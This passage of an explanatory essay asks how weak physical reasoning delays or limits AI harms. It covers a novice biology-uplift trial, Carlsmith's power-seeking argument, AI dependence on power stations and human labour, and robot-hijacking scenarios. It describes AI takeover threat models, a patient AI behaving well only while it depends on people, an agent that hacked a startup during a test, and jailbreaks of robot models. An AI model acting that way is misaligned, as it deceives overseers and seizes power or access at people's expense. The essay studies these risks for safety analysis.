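The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely for those models and users.

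### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. That suggests hands-on skill was a problem. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes hands-on skill, and more than half of the people without AI managed it.

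Researchers at SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, and at the research organization RAND later read the AI group's conversations and lab notebooks. In the task they looked at, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and do the lab work. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Since only 12 succeeded, the lab work looked like the main obstacle.

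But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the numbers come out quite differently:

| How far people in the AI group got | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Chose correctly but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

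Nearly two-thirds of those who requested materials and failed had therefore made a mistake that better advice could have prevented. Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

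Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with today's models. A new trial could well find a larger benefit, though advice that is better on paper might still not get people through the whole sequence.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against relying on lab inexperience for security. It argues that the simplest ways of misusing biology require only basic lab skills. But the participants in the trial had a fully equipped lab and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone trying to make a weapon would face these difficulties, and suppliers or neighbors might notice.

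Lab work holds back trained scientists too. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the lab. The report, *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), found that about 41% of scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one.

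Some physical reasoning in a lab is interpreting results, which a model can do from a photo. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of this, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. A model that is good at these tasks could tell a novice what went wrong in an experiment even if it couldn't hold a pipette. For this kind of harm, testing whether models can diagnose failed experiments is much more relevant than testing robot control.

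### Authority in institutions and armed forces

An automated system can do harm without persuading anyone if an institution already acts on its decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare payments. The system, which was far simpler than today's AI, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and treated the result as evidence that they had been overpaid. The government then pursued repayment through letters, officials and debt collectors.

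In the armed forces, bad perception can be dangerous in itself. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. It could not fire weapons, but it was part of a chain of command that could. An AI with poor visual judgement would be more dangerous in that position than one with good judgement.

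Human soldiers can also refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. An AI commanding human soldiers would depend on their obedience, but one commanding capable military robots would not. Militaries already use AI-controlled drones designed to kill, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat when Perlo, Robey and colleagues wrote *Embodied AI* (2025). The paper also warns that robots could help someone carry out a coup.

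### Which abilities does power-seeking require?

So far, the AI has mostly been a tool, or an agent that went further than it should have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the more extreme possibility that AI systems permanently take power away from people. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to run a factory, cure a disease or win an election can usually do it better with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off.

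Carlsmith describes a scenario in which, by 2070, people can build AI systems that seek power effectively and have strong incentives to do so. In this scenario, systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe enough to use. Some of the systems in use then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and eventually nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Carlsmith counts this as an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the chance of the whole scenario at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

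The systems in the argument have three properties:

- They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world.
- Their model is good enough to predict what would happen if they gained power over people, for example by getting more computers or preventing a shutdown.

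Bodily skill isn't one of these conditions, and having a body isn't enough to meet them. Carlsmith says that an agent needs no particular way of acting on the world, and that even a system that can only answer questions may count. A self-driving car has a body and makes plans, but he doesn't think its model of the world is broad enough to meet the last condition.

Engineering and research could require physical skill, since building a bridge or testing a drug involves more than thinking. But a system only has to be outstanding at some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, and hacking and persuasion can be done at a computer. Carlsmith mentions a stricter condition that he finds clearer, which is that machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. That would include plumbing and machining, but he doesn't think the danger depends on machines meeting this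 condition.

He thinks physical ability affects whether an AI that seeks power will succeed. He lists eleven factors, including secrecy, money, hacking, human labor and automated infrastructure such as factories, vehicles and power grids. General-purpose robots and precise automated manufacturing would give an AI many more options. Developing new technology may require laboratories, workers and experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. It is therefore much easier for an AI to try to gain power than to succeed, and a model that can't plan physical work would have fewer ways to do so.

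Carlsmith also describes "warning shots", in which early agents lie, escape from a test environment or access resources without permission. The agent that hacked a startup during a test looks like an example, but an agent can break into a computer without any plan to gain power, simply by pursuing its assigned task too persistently. The incident is better evidence that AI companies can't fully contain their agents than that the agents want to take over.

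### Who would run the power stations?

An AI that got rid of people would have to take over the work they do to keep it running. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chip factories need pure chemicals and thousands of specialized parts, whose raw materials come from mines. Each is a bottleneck, because electricity is no use without working chips. Models that can't reliably plan how to machine a small brass part are a long way from running this system by themselves. On this argument, an AI can't take over until it has capable robots or enough human cooperation.

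Computers would not all stop at once, though. If 10% of an AI's working chips failed each year and it couldn't replace any, about half would be left after six and a half years and 12% after twenty. Electricity would probably be the more urgent problem, because a coal-fired power station runs out of fuel within months without deliveries. An AI that needed only a small part of its computers might keep going for years on solar panels and batteries, until something broke that it couldn't repair.

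One reply is that an AI could have people do this work for a long time. In the early twentieth century, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, administered a country of about 300 million, while others mined the coal and drove the trains. Their rule depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and police, and it ended when too few people were willing to cooperate. An AI would be similarly dependent as long as it needed workers, so people who realized what was happening could still go on strike or cut the power.

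People may also solve the AI's problem by building robots. Companies want robots that can work profitably in factories and mines, and many will want AI to help design them. An AI that could wait would not need to build the first generation secretly or by itself, so the need for robots would probably delay it but not stop it permanently. A patient AI might also behave well for as long as it depended on people, so we could infer little from its good behavior in those years about what it would do later.

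Finally, an AI could cause a catastrophe without surviving it. A person might use an AI to start an epidemic, a military system might set off a nuclear war by mistake, or an agent might pursue a goal that gives no weight to its own survival. In all these cases, people would die even if nobody were left to run the power stations afterwards. The loss of power would discourage an AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goals, but this is reassuring only about AIs of that kind.

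The need for power stations is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines could soon take over permanently and do without people. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could rule through people, and almost no reason to doubt that one could help to cause mass death.

### What robots would add

Robots would let an AI act in places where it now needs a person. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, became available while millions of robots were in use. Its greatest concern is robots that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and run advanced AI on board. An attacker, or the AI itself, might take control of many such robots through a single software update or a shared weakness.

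The harm would depend on the attacker and the robots. An individual might use a hijacked household robot to threaten someone. In the worst case Vermeer and colleagues describe, a hostile state or an AI beyond human control coordinates robots, vehicles and drones to attack a major port and block the emergency services. They don't cover robots that a state builds for its own wars, so this isn't a full account of the military risks.

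An AI could misuse a self-driving car without knowing how to steer, by giving it a destination and leaving the driving to the car's software. Similarly, the models in Anthropic's study did better with robots when a trained policy handled the movements. A hijacker is still limited by what the robot can do. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid, so the RAND paper recommends giving robots only the strength, speed, sensors and computing power that their job requires. It also suggests limiting software updates to authorized charging stations with a wired connection. But general-purpose robots are valuable because they can do many things, and the paper acknowledges that bans would be costly and hard to enforce.

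Perlo and colleagues describe risks that apply even without a takeover. Researchers have already tricked the language models in commercial robots into ignoring their safety rules, which could let someone make a robot hurt people. Robots can also carry cameras and microphones into rooms that would never have a fixed camera. Robot owners could also become less dependent on workers.

Accidents are the one risk that weak physical reasoning makes worse. A household robot that doesn't understand why a full glass shouldn't go on a tilted table will break glasses, and one that misjudges a staircase could fall on someone. Robots trained in simulation may also behave unexpectedly in the real world.

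### How soon could robots replace workers?

Robots' abilities are uneven. According to Perlo and colleagues, by 2025 robots had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation, but developers were slow to pair the newest AI models with good enough hardware. Even the best general models often fail at tabletop tasks when they control a robot. Running a mine without people would require much more reliable robots, including robots that can repair each other.

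The number of robots produced matters as much as their skill. Vermeer and colleagues cite a December 2024 forecast by the market research firm ABI Research that shipments of mobile robots would reach 2.8 million by 2030. If that is a yearly figure, it would take more than twelve years at that rate to build 35 million robots, a number equal to about 1% of the world's workforce. Many mobile robots also only carry goods around warehouses. But if production doubled every year, factories would reach 35 million within four years. The growth rate is therefore a better guide to how long the delay might last than the number of robots in use today.

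An AI might also need far fewer robots than there are human workers, because it wouldn't have to grow food, teach children or run hospitals. But making chips depends on suppliers all over the world, and nobody knows how small an industry could be and still produce them.

### Delayed, limited or unaffected

Weak physical reasoning delays harms that can't happen until machines acquire the missing skill, and limits the scale of harms that can already happen but can't easily grow. The table sorts the main cases, assuming the AI has the other abilities it needs.

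| Harm | Who or what takes the physical step | Effect of weak physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data, fraud and mass persuasion | Nobody, or the victim | None |
| Switching off power grids and other infrastructure | The equipment's own controls | Little, except where lasting damage requires knowledge of the equipment |
| Harmful decisions by institutions | Officials and staff | None; poor perception may cause the harm |
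| A weapon that a person builds with AI help | The person | Delays it, but less as the advice improves |
| Secret projects with many unwitting helpers | People who don't know the plan | Limits their scale |
| Attacks with hijacked robots | The robots | Limits their scale to what the robots can do |
| Permanent takeover without human workers | Robots that don't yet exist in sufficient numbers or quality | Delays it, probably by years |
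| Rule by an AI through human workers | People who cooperate or obey | Little |

Weapons are the hardest case to classify. If the main obstacle is hands-on skill, a novice may need months of practice however good the model is. If the main obstacle is bad advice from the model, the delay could end with the next model. The mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found suggest that bad advice caused a large part of the delay. A trained biologist who wanted to do harm would need less help with the lab work, so a model's weak physical reasoning would hold that person back less than it would a novice.
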